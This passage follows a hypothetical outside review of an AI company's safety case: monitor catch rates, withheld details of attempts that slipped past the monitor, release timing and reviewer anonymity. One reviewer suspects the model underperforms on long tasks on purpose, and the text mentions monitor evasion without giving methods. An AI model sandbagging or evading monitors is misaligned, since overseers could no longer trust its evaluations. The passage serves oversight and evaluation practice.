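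The reviewers publish their own report, with both sets of results and the calculation. If Alder wrote the summary, it could truthfully say that "independent reviewers tested our monitoring and agreed that the risk is low" without telling readers that the monitor misses about half of all attempts. For each fault, the reviewers state what is wrong, why it matters and what Alder should do, which makes it harder to hide a serious problem in vague language. They also say that they did not examine the part of the safety case about weapons, so that nobody mistakes their report for approval of the whole document.

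An engineer tells the reviewers that her team switched off the monitor on some projects to save money. The reviewers confirm this gap in coverage in Alder's records and publish the three-quarters figure without mentioning her. Readers still learn about the gap, and other engineers have less reason to keep quiet in future reviews.

Alder wants to release the model in three weeks, but a full review will take nine. Before the review starts, Alder and the reviewers agree that the reviewers will publish their main findings on the day of release and the full report six weeks later, whatever it concludes. Customers can then consider the findings before relying on the model, and Alder cannot delay bad news indefinitely. However, the reviewers risk having to correct the findings they publish first.

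Publishing a draft before release would give outside critics more influence. For a model that Alder runs on its own computers, the delay may not be worth it, because the company can restrict or withdraw the model if a critic later finds a serious problem. A month's consultation would be much easier to justify if Alder planned to let people download the model, because it could not recall every copy.

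**Redaction.** The full report describes how 16 of the reviewers' attempts got past the monitor. Publishing this could help others do the same, so the reviewers replace it with a note: "We have withheld two pages describing the 16 missed attempts. They are the basis for our 68% figure." Alder can propose other cuts, but the reviewers decide whether each one is justified and say publicly if Alder insists on one they think is excessive. A government institute and two outside specialists read the full version and may notice if the reviewers have misunderstood what counts as a missed attempt.

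Alder gets ten working days to correct factual errors and can attach a response of any length, but it cannot edit the reviewers' conclusions. Alder replies that it has extended the monitor to all of the model's work. The reviewers check this and add that the change raises the chance of catching an attempt from 51% to 68%. They leave the original figure in the report because readers should know what Alder believed was adequate when it wrote the safety case.

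They also invite comments from anyone else and publish their answers. A statistician writes that 50 attempts are too few for much precision, and that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 79%. She is right, so the reviewers stage 150 more attempts. Checking her point required only two numbers from the report and none of the withheld pages.

The fourth reviewer disagrees with the overall verdict. He suspects that Alder 3 may be failing long tasks on purpose, in which case its failures would not be evidence that it is safe. The report includes his argument and the other reviewers' reply, but doesn't name him, so that he can disagree without becoming a public critic of his colleagues.

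With only four reviewers, people in the field may guess who he is. Omitting all four names would protect him better, but readers could not check whether any reviewer used to work for Alder. Illinois requires audit reports to list the staff involved, but that rule suits compliance audits better than disputed scientific judgements. The non-profit could instead publish the names and conflicts of interest of all its staff, without saying who worked on which review. Whichever it chooses, the next reviewers will know to check early whether Alder's models are hiding what they can do.
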